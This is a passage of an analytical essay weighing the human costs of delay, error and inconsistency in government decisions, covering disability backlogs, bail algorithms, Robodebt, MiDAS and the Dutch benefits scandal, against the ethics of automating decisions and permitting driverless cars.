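Government officials decide who gets a disability pension, who may stay in a country and who is jailed before trial. They can do harm through delay, error or inconsistency. Delay can leave people without money they are entitled to. Error means refusing a person who qualifies or approving one who doesn't. Inconsistency means that the result of a case depends on which official decides it. A machine might improve one of these and worsen another. For example, software that instantly refused everybody would end delay and inconsistency, but it would wrongly refuse everyone who qualified.

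### Deaths and bankruptcies in the disability queue

The Social Security Administration pays benefits to Americans who can't work because of a lasting illness or injury. Staff in state offices make the first decision. A refused applicant can ask other staff to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, then go to an appeals council. People who applied in fiscal 2015 and appealed waited a median of 839 days for a final answer.

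The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, matched these appeals with death and bankruptcy records. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020) reports that 109,725 of the people who appealed from fiscal 2008 through 2019 died before receiving a final decision, about 1.2% of the total. From fiscal 2014 through 2019, about 48,000 people, or 1.3% of those who appealed, went bankrupt while they waited.

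SSA's actuary later estimated that 30,000 people died in 2023 while waiting for a decision, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Does the Social Security Administration estimate that 30,000 Americans die annually* (2025). That is much higher than GAO's total, which averages about 9,100 deaths a year, but GAO counted only people who had appealed, and the actuary's estimate seems to include people waiting for a first decision.

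On September 30, 2026, 911,000 people were waiting for a first decision on a Social Security disability claim, which took 185 days on average, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). Another 358,000 were waiting for a hearing, up from 281,000 a year earlier.

### Dying while waiting and dying because of it

The number of people who die while waiting for a disability hearing is a poor guide to the effect of waiting. People apply for disability benefits because they are ill, so some would die during any wait, and GAO had no data on causes of death. GAO cites SSA's actuaries, who found that people awaiting a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of the general population, after adjusting for age and sex. But their death rate in 2017 was 0.919%, about a quarter of the 3.56% among people recently approved for benefits. The rate is higher among approved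 applicants because the sickest people tend to be approved first.

The bankruptcies are also hard to interpret. GAO found that about 45,000 applicants went bankrupt before applying and 90,000 after their final decision. Of those who went bankrupt while waiting, about half eventually lost their appeals, so a quicker decision would have brought them no benefits. Research summarized by the Becker Friedman Institute also found that applicants are often already in financial trouble when they apply.

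An estimate of the deaths that delay causes would need this calculation:

deaths from delay = applicants entitled to benefits × years of waiting × added yearly risk of death from going unpaid

GAO's data help estimate the first term, since 49% of the people whose appeals had ended won benefits. The second term should include only the waiting that a faster decision would remove. By law, disability insurance payments start five months after a disability begins, and most recipients wait two years for public health insurance through Medicare. *SSDI Beneficiaries Had Elevated Mortality During The 2-Year Waiting Period For Medicare* (2026) concerns deaths during the Medicare wait, which would exist even if SSA decided every claim in a day.

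The added risk is the hardest term to estimate, because SSA does not award benefits at random. *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives* (Gelber, Moore and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem by using a feature of the benefit formula. In 2020 a recipient got 90 cents for each dollar of average past monthly earnings up to $960, and 32 cents for each dollar above that, up to a second threshold. People's health would not otherwise change abruptly at $960, so if the trend in death rates changes there, the change in benefits is probably the reason.

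Using records of 3.6 million people who began receiving benefits between 1997 and 2009, the team estimated that an extra $1,000 a year lowered the yearly death rate of lower-income recipients by 0.18 to 0.35 percentage points. It found no solid evidence of an effect on higher-income recipients. This is good evidence that disability payments keep some poor people alive. But the study examined the size of payments, not their timing, and applicants who win may receive back pay for the months they waited.

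*The effect of disability insurance receipt on mortality* (Black, French and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite for some applicants. The researchers compared people whom SSA had randomly assigned to lenient or strict judges, much as Angelova and colleagues did with bail. Winning benefits raised borderline applicants' chance of dying within ten years by 2.8 percentage points but lowered the chance for sicker applicants. A possible explanation is that borderline applicants are healthier if they keep working, while sicker ones need the income and insurance more.

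If the hearing queue stays at its current 358,000 people, applicants spend a total of 358,000 person-years waiting each year. If 49% of them are entitled to benefits, they spend about 175,000 of those person-years without money they should have.

| Added yearly risk from going unpaid | Deaths from delay per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points (invented) | about 175 |
| 0.5 percentage points (invented) | about 880 |
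| 0.919 percentage points (every death blamed on delay) | about 1,610 |

The last row is close to an upper limit, though people who deserve to win are probably sicker than others in the queue, which would raise the limit somewhat. Scaling up the finding about $1,000 in proportion would give an impossible answer. The poorest recipients in that study received about $10,400 a year, so by that method losing it all would add 2.2 to 3.6 percentage points to their yearly risk of death, far more than the entire death rate in the hearing queue.

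GAO's count leaves out the first stage, where faster decisions might save more lives. Gelber and colleagues found the largest effects among people whom examiners approved without an appeal, among those with conditions such as cancer and heart disease, and in the period when payments began.

Delay also causes harm that death counts don't include. Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015), in *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, used differences in examiners' speed to show that applicants who waited longer worked and earned less for several years afterward. Prenovitz (2016) found that longer waits made people rate their own health lower. The Center for Retirement Research's *Long Wait Times Deter Disability Applicants* describes people who are put off applying at all, so a queue may be shorter because fewer people applied.

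### A simulation of bail decisions

Bail data are better for measuring error, because a released defendant's later conduct gives some indication of whether the judge was right. In the best-known study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases to predict how defendants would behave if released, and compared its choices with those of judges.

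As in the research on overrides, no one can observe how defendants jailed by a judge would have behaved if released. They might not have behaved like released defendants with the same criminal history, since the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the data.

The team dealt with this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know what the lenient judge's 90 did after release. The model picks the 10 riskiest of them to jail, leaving 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge. The researchers can then compare the two groups of 80 without guessing what any jailed person would have done.

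In one simulation, using the model to decide whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider, but the paper reports reductions in every category of crime, including violence. The model could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

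If courts achieved even half the second figure, many thousands of people would avoid jail. But the model decided no real cases, and the simulation assumes courts would follow its ranking. Judges may also care about things the model was not trained to predict, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues discuss at length.

### What happened when courts used risk scores

Results from real courts have been much less impressive. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research and concluded that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often reject the scores, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it.

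The tools are also weaker than the model in the simulation. Most use older statistical methods, often a short list of weighted factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure. This measure is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend or miss court as riskier than one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

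*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores defendants on nine factors, such as age and past convictions, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release without payment. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly selected hearings and not in another 943.

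Seeing the tool's recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with it from about 30% to 25% of cases, but did not change the judge's overall error rate. The tool on its own tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

These are interim results from one county, so they don't refute the New York simulation, which used a more flexible model. They do show that the argument against requiring human decision-makers depends on which tool would replace them. In Dane County, replacing the judge with the tool the court had would probably have led to more mistakes.

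### The same claim before different judges

American asylum decisions vary widely from judge to judge. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how often immigration judges in the same court granted asylum to people from the same country. In the Miami court, one judge granted 5% of claims from Colombians and another granted 88%.

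If the two judges saw a similar mix of claims, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them (88 − 5). If the law gives each claim a single right answer, one judge was wrong in every disagreement, so their error rates add up to at least 83% and average more than 41%. These figures don't show which judge made more mistakes.

A machine would give two identical files the same answer, which would be fairer, but it could still be wrong about both. If a court applied the stricter Miami judge's standard to everyone, its decisions would become consistent, but it might send many more people back to danger.

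Benefit decisions also vary between judges, which let Black and colleagues compare lenient and strict ones. French and Song (2012), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, found that more than 60% of people whom a disability judge refused later got benefits. Some had become sicker in the meantime. Others had probably qualified all along, in which case the first judge's error delayed their benefits by months or years.

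### Robodebt

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have all had disasters with automated welfare systems. Australia's system, which became known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. Benefits depend on a person's actual earnings in each fortnight, so the method failed for anyone with irregular work.

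Suppose a woman is unemployed and earns nothing for half the year, claims benefits honestly, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 before the year ends. Averaging spreads that income evenly over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she owes money.

Before Robodebt, officials would often have asked a welfare recipient's employer for payroll records. Under the new system, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

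People made the most important decisions in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and the software applied their unlawful rule as intended. The royal commission's 2023 report found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that income averaging had no proper legal basis. Ministers and senior officials went ahead, and the scheme continued for years after tribunal members began ruling against it.

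### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures didn't match. If the person didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds.

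Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 on the results of the state's own review. MiDAS made 40,195 fraud findings alone, and 85% of them were wrong, or about 34,000 false accusations. An employee played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong.

Human involvement appears to have roughly halved the error rate, but the comparison is not a fair test because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even with human involvement, a 44% rate of false accusations is terrible, and employees who knew the software had flagged someone may have found it hard to set that suspicion aside. Managers were responsible for letting the software issue accusations without review, and the agency cut its staff heavily around the time it introduced the system.

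### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people were involved throughout the checks on childcare benefit applications. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of error or fraud, and employees reviewed the riskiest. Being a foreign national could raise an applicant's score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the employees received no explanation of why the model had flagged a family.

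Officials imposed the punishments, based on their reading of the law. A parent who had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Over several years, this often added up to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Some of the worst treatment did not involve the model. In one investigation, officials stopped payments to about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency.

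The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. It is unclear how much of the harm the model caused, since officials had begun treating parents this way years before it existed. The model did direct officials' attention disproportionately toward immigrants.

### Cheap decisions and the number of people harmed

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people caused all three disasters. A rule requiring a human decision would not have protected the Dutch families, whose files had human reviewers. It might have helped in Australia and Michigan, because removing people from the process let those governments pursue far more cases. Australian officials had handled about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, while Robodebt could send that many notices in a week.

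In the cost formula, automation of this kind raises N, the number of decisions. Suppose officials investigate 20,000 people a year and wrongly accuse 10% of them, or 2,000 people. A machine that wrongly accuses only 5% would still accuse 50,000 people wrongly if it investigated a million because each case now costs almost nothing.

More decisions can also be good, since a cheap system for paying benefits could reach people who now give up on applying. The benefit of automation depends on whether the agency uses it to pay people or to take money from them. The argument from delay depends on agencies using it to pay people, but Robodebt and MiDAS were used to take money from them.

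### More staff and simpler rules

The argument against human-decision requirements also depends on the requirement being what keeps people waiting, which is doubtful for disability benefits. In the late 2010s, when people also decided these claims, SSA typically made a first decision in 110 to 120 days, according to AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans. By fiscal 2024 the average was about 230 days, and Public Health Watch (2025) reports that SSA blamed the increase largely on a shortage of staff in state offices. Most of the extra delay therefore appears to come from understaffing rather than from the use of human decision-makers.

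Waits for Social Security hearings have fallen a long way in the past while human judges still made the decisions. According to an inspector general's report summarized by FEDweek, the hearing backlog fell from more than 1.1 million to about 350,000 between 2016 and 2022, and the average wait fell from 543 days to 333. The Social Security Administration had tried 45 initiatives and couldn't say which of them worked, so the drop isn't clear evidence for hiring more judges.

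SSA's *Workload and Outcome Measures* shows that the agency completed 2.36 million first-time claims in fiscal 2025 and received 2.1 million. At that pace, the 911,000 claims now pending amount to only four to five months of work. Extra examiners hired for a few years could clear most of them.

Simpler rules are another remedy, and they don't require a machine to make decisions. SSA already speeds up claims from people with certain diseases that almost always qualify, such as some advanced cancers. Congress could shorten the Medicare wait for more patients, as bills introduced in 2025 proposed. The Dutch could have ended much of their scandal by asking parents to repay only what they had been overpaid.

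A supporter of automation can answer that legislatures have had decades to pay for enough staff and haven't done so. If the realistic choice is between a good machine now and more examiners someday, people already waiting are better off with the machine. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the harm from requiring human decision-makers depend on a prediction about budgets. It also leaves legislatures with much of the responsibility for the delay.

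SSA's recent record shows how hard it is to tell whether a queue has improved. The agency credits a "digital-first" strategy for faster service, and first-time claims pending fell by 23% between the end of fiscal 2024 and the end of fiscal 2026, according to AMAC's *SSA Reports Shorter Wait Times, Smaller Disability Backlog in 2026* (2026). SSA also lost nearly 8,000 more employees than it hired. But in the second of those two years, pending first-time claims rose by about 26,000 and pending hearings by 77,000. If examiners refuse claims faster, some applicants just move from the first queue to a later one. Others may give up. In interviews reported in IBTimes UK's *Social Security Chaos as 7,100 Sacked Workers Leave Disability Claims in Purgatory*, staff of nonprofit groups said that long waits and automated systems had led some people to abandon their claims.

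### Machines that refuse and machines that approve

Britain had a smaller version of Robodebt in autumn 2025, when the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families. It had matched its files with border records that seemed to show the families had left the country for good. Many had only been on vacation, but the records were missing their return journeys, in some cases because they had come home to Northern Ireland through Dublin. During its pilot, HMRC had checked payroll records for signs of a current job in Britain, but it dropped this check when it expanded the scheme. After complaints, it restored the check and apologized. Its own review found that most of the families were still entitled to the money.

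The match saved HMRC time but created a delay for the families, who then had to prove that they lived in Britain. A quick payroll check would have prevented many of the mistakes without needing a person to do it, which weakens the case for a general rule that people must make such decisions. But any official who had phoned a few of the families before stopping their payments would have discovered the problem.

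Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for visitor visas. The software can approve the eligibility part of routine applications, but only an officer can refuse an applicant. In 2022 the department said that it was assessing these routine applications 87% faster. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, and a system like this can still let in people who should not qualify or leave harder cases waiting. For disability benefits, though, the same division of work would let a machine pay the most obvious claims at once, including many from the very sick people who probably most need prompt payment. California's rule for health insurers also reserves refusals for people. Requiring a human decision only for refusals would cause far less delay than requiring one in every case.

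## Whether a death caused by the rule counts like a death caused by a machine

To conclude that lawmakers should relax a human-decision requirement because a machine would kill fewer people than human deciders would, one must also assume that a death caused by the law excluding the machine matters as much, or nearly as much, as a death the machine causes. Most public arguments for driverless cars rely on this assumption without defending it, and in the best-known recent one it comes from medicine.

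### The comparison with a stopped trial

In a December 2025 *New York Times* essay, Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at the Pennsylvania health system Geisinger, called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". In a passage that Schneier quotes, Slotkin explained that researchers end some trials early because a treatment works so well that "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". He compared Waymo's cars to the treatment and human driving to the placebo.

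Fleetwood (2017), in *Public Health, Ethics, and Autonomous Vehicles*, had already made the public-health case, putting the potential saving at nearly 30,000 American lives a year. Slotkin's comparison adds the moral claim, spelled out in Hospitalogy (2026), a newsletter on the health-care business, that the burden of proof now falls on those who keep self-driving cars off the road.

Schneier set this beside the opposite comparison, from a co-author of a book on automated driving, who thought regulators would have halted any drug trial with so many deaths. The co-author also thought that a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse a death by saying that people die of cancer anyway. Several of Schneier's readers objected that trials do roughly allow this, because what matters is whether more patients die with the drug than without it. The readers are right, but the co-author's demand for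 a thorough investigation of each death is still reasonable.

Slotkin's version has more serious problems. A drug trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so the two groups differ only by chance and by treatment. Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or human drivers, and Waymo chose the streets, so its comparison relies on statistical adjustments. The difference in injury crashes is so large that poor matching probably doesn't explain it, but the same method would be much less convincing for a company whose cars seemed 10% safer.

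Hospitalogy argues that a monitoring board would end a drug trial that showed "this magnitude of mortality reduction", but the figures it cites are for crashes, and Waymo has driven too few miles to show a reduction in deaths. Boards also normally decide in advance how strong the evidence must be to stop a trial, because researchers who stop at a favorable moment tend to overestimate the benefit. No regulator set such a threshold for robotaxis.

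Waymo assessed its own cars, whereas a drug trial's monitoring board is independent of the drug's maker. Daniel Kraft, a physician who supports Slotkin's campaign, told Hospitalogy that no American body is really built to "stop the trial". He wants Congress to create one that could halt unsafe tests of automated vehicles and end what he calls the "human-driver placebo arm". Slotkin proposes a joint working group of NHTSA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Both proposals imply that no institution yet exists for cars that would make it reasonable to trust an early stop.

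The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would require companies to write a "safety case" for their vehicles but would not require the government to verify it, according to a truckers' association quoted in Land Line's *Don’t take the driverless trucking company’s word for it, OOIDA says* (2026). The association's members compete with driverless trucks, but Consumer Reports, which has no such stake, also objected that manufacturers could certify their own safety claims.

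Consent is another difference. Patients agree to join a trial and robotaxi passengers agree to ride, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the car has agreed to nothing. Senator Edward Markey complained of companies "experimenting without guardrails on our public roads", as quoted in Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles under fire for safety concerns, lack of transparency*. But pedestrians never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, including drunk ones. Elected governments make that choice for everyone through licensing and traffic law, and they could do the same for machines. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, commissioned a poll in which 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns (*New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards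 for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

A patient who takes a new drug gets both its benefits and its side effects, but a robotaxi can benefit its passenger while endangering a cyclist.

### What the doctors' letter asks for

In May 2026 Slotkin, the cardiologist Eric Topol and 18 other clinicians, including a former US surgeon general, published an open letter, Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths*. It calls on Congress and NHTSA to make every operator of automated vehicles report its crash rate per mile and where its cars drive. Operators currently have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies that keep their mileage private. The signatories also want independent auditors to check the companies' figures against police reports, insurance claims and medical records.

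They ask states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage deployment "where the data supports it". They say New York, Massachusetts, Washington State, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. have blocked the cars or are trying to. They also want governments to plan for drivers who lose their jobs, and describe foreseeable job losses that nobody prepares for as a "preventable harm".

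The letter is more cautious than the essay. Its proposed audits would provide much of the independent monitoring that the comparison with a trial assumes. But it doesn't specify how much evidence a city should have before lifting a barrier.

In Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*, Slotkin says that neither he nor Topol is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in any company that makes automated vehicles. Hospitalogy, which supports the letter, goes further than the letter does, writing that slowing the technology to protect drivers means "slow-walking 39,000 deaths a year". That counts every American road death as one that robotaxis could prevent now. The newsletter is more careful about unemployment, noting its link to earlier death. If losing their jobs shortens some drivers' lives, those deaths also belong in the comparison.

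### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who pushes a stranger into a river does something worse than someone who fails to throw a rope. A defender of the requirement could say that a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian does harm, while a legislature that keeps robotaxis out merely allows human drivers to go on crashing. If so, a death under the rule should count for less. (Psychologists who regard this way of judging as a mistake call it omission bias.)

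A legislature that forbids a safer option resembles someone who stops a bystander from throwing a rope to a drowning person, which is worse than failing to help. One reply is that a drunk driver who kills someone is still the killer, but this only reduces the legislature's share of the blame. Another is that the legislature may have good reason to distrust the machine. This reply depends on the evidence and would lose its force if the machine proved safer.

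The distinction also depends on what state law already allowed. Colorado already allowed driverless trucks, so blocking them required a new law, which its 2026 bill would have been. New York already required a person behind the wheel, so its legislators could keep robotaxis out by doing nothing. It is hard to believe that this difference would make an extra death in Colorado matter more than one in New York.

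A more basic difficulty is that permitting a machine is also a way of allowing harm. When a legislature lets Waymo operate and one of its cars kills someone, the legislature has allowed a company to impose a risk, just as it allows millions of drivers to impose one. In both cases it allows the harm rather than doing it directly, so from its position the two kinds of death are alike. But a government that operates the machine itself, as Australia's did with Robodebt, does the harm directly.

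The comparison with medicine obscures the fact that road deaths are usually caused by another person, whereas a patient who gets a placebo is killed by a disease. So even someone who cares a great deal about the difference between doing and allowing harm has no obvious reason to prefer a human driver to a machine.

A legislator might still want to count each harm involving the machine as w harms. The machine would remain the better choice as long as the human rate of harm was more than w times the machine's rate. Since Waymo's cars have 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, w could be as high as 5.5. For a car that was only 10% safer than human drivers, w could be no higher than about 1.1. A legislator with a moderate preference for avoiding harm by machines would therefore reject a slightly safer car but accept one with Waymo's record.

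### Named victims and statistical ones

When a robotaxi kills someone, the victim can be identified and there may be a video, but no one can identify the people who died because a city kept robotaxis out, since nobody can tell which crashes a machine would have avoided. Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* gives the example of the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, when stalled Waymos made the news but the hundred or so Americans who die on the roads on an average day did not.

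There can be good reasons to give priority to saving an identifiable person. Rescuers spend heavily to save one trapped miner because that miner will otherwise almost certainly die, while the same money spent on road safety would slightly reduce the risk to thousands of people. But a legislature deciding whether to allow robotaxis can't identify in advance the people whom either the machines or human drivers will kill. The difference is that deaths caused by machines are more visible afterward. That doesn't make them worse, though it explains why a politician might fear them more.

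### When different people die

Replacing human drivers with machines would also change who dies. Even if everyone's risk fell, the machines would kill some people who would otherwise have lived. But those people could not have known this in advance, and each would have had good reason to choose the lower risk. Changing who dies is a much stronger objection when a whole group can expect to be worse off.

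Slotkin recounts that early airbags opened so forcefully they could kill people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults sitting close to the dashboard. Regulators kept the airbags but let carmakers reduce the force, and the new designs had reached most cars by 1998.

In InDaily's *Designed to kill?* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, describes how a driverless vehicle's design could shift risk from its passengers to people outside. He imagines a bus that must either endanger its passengers or hit a lone cyclist. If its makers care only about the number of lives saved, the bus should hit the cyclist, which makes it dangerous to be near.

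To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses an invented city of a million people who each either travel by car or cycle.

| Group | People | Deaths a year with human drivers | Deaths a year with machines | Yearly risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 900,000 | 90 | 36 | falls from 10 to 4 |
| Cyclists | 100,000 | 10 | 14 | rises from 10 to 14 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 | falls from 10 to 5 |

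Switching would halve the number of deaths, but four more cyclists would die each year. If only the total matters, the city should switch. A cyclist can object that this makes cycling more dangerous to benefit people who travel by car. A German ethics report from 2017 supports this objection. According to a commenter on Schneier's blog, one of its rules is that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved.

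Some of the conflict would disappear in a real city. If cyclists also traveled by car as much as everyone else, the switch would lower their risk in cars by 6 per 100,000 and raise their risk on bicycles by 4, so they would be safer overall. People who can't afford to travel by car would still be worse off. The city could also slow the vehicles down, which Sparrow points out would solve such problems. If slower driving near bicycles cut cyclists' deaths to eight, both groups would be safer than with human drivers, though journeys would take longer.

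The argument from lives saved is therefore much stronger when no group's risk rises, as seems to be true of Waymo for the main categories of road users. If one group's risk rises and the city can't fix the machine, the city has to decide whether 54 fewer deaths among car occupants justify four more among cyclists. Many people would say yes, but it would be wrong to present the result as a gain for everyone.

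### Risks that people control themselves

In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, interviewer Ailsa Chang told Slotkin that she wanted a human to be able to intervene in a risky situation, and asked whether this was illogical. He called it a natural fear of things we think we can't control, and compared it to the confidence of someone who drives after two drinks. In his later essay, he wrote that nearly every driver believes they are better than average.

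This belief may help explain why people hold machines to such a high standard. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* cites a British survey in which only 18% of respondents were comfortable with driverless cars that were as safe as the average human driver. Some of the people who think they drive better than average are right, and a careful, sober driver has good reason not to trade a low risk for an average one. But that driver would lose by switching to a car with Waymo's record only if their own rate of injury crashes were less than a fifth of the average. People are also entitled to accept some extra danger to themselves to stay in control.

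The wish for control is a reason to let people drive themselves, which a city can do while allowing robotaxis. It doesn't support requiring a human driver in every vehicle, because passengers and pedestrians don't control a taxi even when a human drives it.

### From permitting machines to forbidding drivers

Slotkin and Topol's letter argues for allowing machines to drive and says its signatories "are not asking anyone to surrender their keys". Slotkin's later essay suggests that people should eventually prefer the machine, and ends by predicting that driving will become a choice, "and one you'll have to explain".

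Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, think the argument leads to a ban on human driving. They start from the premise that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to endanger others without their consent. Society already forbids drunk driving because it exposes others to unnecessary danger. Once driverless cars are safer for third parties, sober human drivers do too. At that point, they conclude, human drivers will be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots" and driving should be illegal. Until then, they think selling driverless cars is unethical.

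They expect lawsuits to push legislatures toward a ban. Someone hurt by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to switch off a safer automated system. Victims could also sue carmakers for selling vehicles that people can drive manually. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) also favor keeping human drivers out of regular traffic once automated cars are significantly safer, though they look for a way to accommodate people who love driving.

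Bhargava and Berkey, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, make the most detailed case in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They argue that if automated cars were as easy to obtain as ordinary ones, comparable in cost, as effective and reliable for getting around, and less risky to other people, driving would break the principle that they think best explains why drunk driving is wrong. Under this principle, when two available means serve a goal equally well, people must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk, even if the safer one requires a modest sacrifice. They count the lost pleasure of driving as a modest sacrifice, and note that people could still drive on racetracks.

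Bhargava and Berkey then argue that governments would be justified in banning the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads, comparing the ban to mandatory vaccination. A vaccine protects a population best when nearly everyone takes it, and automated cars may likewise become safer as more of them communicate with each other. They cite estimates that the cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50%, and 21,700 at 90%. Each additional percentage point would save about 210 lives between 10% and 50% and about 300 between 50% and 90%, so the last people to switch would matter most. Slotkin told NHPR that the benefits might instead be disproportionately large early on, though he said nobody fully knows. If he is right, forcing the last holdouts to switch would save fewer lives than the vaccine comparison suggests.

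Bhargava and Berkey think a ban on selling ordinary cars is even easier to justify than a vaccine mandate, because it involves no injection and exposes people only to a smaller amount of the same kind of risk. They are right about the injection, but their claim about risk is doubtful because a software fault or a cyberattack could affect thousands of cars at once, a risk that human drivers don't pose.

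Judging drivers by their average also creates a problem. Suppose that 90% of drivers cause harm at a rate of 0.5 and the other 10% at a rate of 5.5, so that the average is 1. A machine with a rate of 0.9 is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than nine drivers out of ten. Replacing every driver with the machine would reduce total harm by 10%, but most people would have to use a car that put others at greater risk than their own driving did. Replacing only the reckless tenth would reduce total harm by 46%. If Bhargava and Berkey's own principle were applied person by person, only the reckless drivers would be in the wrong. The problem disappears with a machine as safe as Waymo's appear to be, because its rate in this example would be 0.18, which is lower than even the careful drivers' rate.

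The conditions for a ban on human driving are a long way off. Bhargava and Berkey are writing about cars that can drive anywhere without human attention, whereas Waymo's drive in areas the company has mapped. Bhargava and Berkey also oppose an immediate ban, because many people could not afford to replace their cars, and suggest tax credits or government buybacks to speed the change.

### The reply from freedom

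Engineering Ethics Blog (2019) defends the freedom that cars gave Americans, especially women, to go wherever they wanted without consulting a train schedule. It admits that an automated car that follows its passenger's orders would seem to preserve this freedom. A ban on human driving would take away the choice to drive oneself. A commenter on Schneier's blog feared a larger loss, because a government could easily control self-driving cars centrally. A government that could stop every car remotely would have a new power over people's movements, which could do harm even if few people died on the roads.

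The North Dakota University System essay questions whether better safety alone can create a duty to use the machine. It argues that limiting free choice requires extraordinary evidence, and that people who hand over too many decisions may lose the ability to make them. It allows for a duty only if the technology greatly reduces serious risks to people who have not agreed to them, no considerably better alternative exists, the remaining risk is fairly distributed, and the burden on the user is not excessive. The condition about alternatives is important because devices that stop cars from speeding might prevent many deaths while leaving people at the wheel.

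This reply is a strong objection to banning human driving, though it is weaker when the driver endangers other people. It does not support laws that require a human driver, because those laws also restrict freedom. The same essay observes that a driverless car could free people with certain medical conditions from depending on neighbors and bus schedules. Requiring a paid driver in every robotaxi would make that independence more expensive, and a rule that made the service unprofitable would take it away.

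## What the count of lives leaves out

Requiring humans to make decisions may protect something that matters more than the deaths or losses it causes. The freedom to drive is a weak example, because it gives a city no reason to ban self-driving cars. Stronger examples come from law and military ethics, and from the fear that people will lose their influence over society if they hand over enough decisions to machines, even if each handover helps them.

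### The right to a human decision

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, reports that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed a right of this kind. It distinguishes between a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of the machine beforehand, and a rule that excludes machines from that kind of decision altogether. If a machine makes fewer errors than officials, excluding it gives up the whole gain, while a right to contest affects only the cases that people challenge.

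The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells a story that shows why people might want such a right. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, but nobody discovered this until one conscientious person looked into it.

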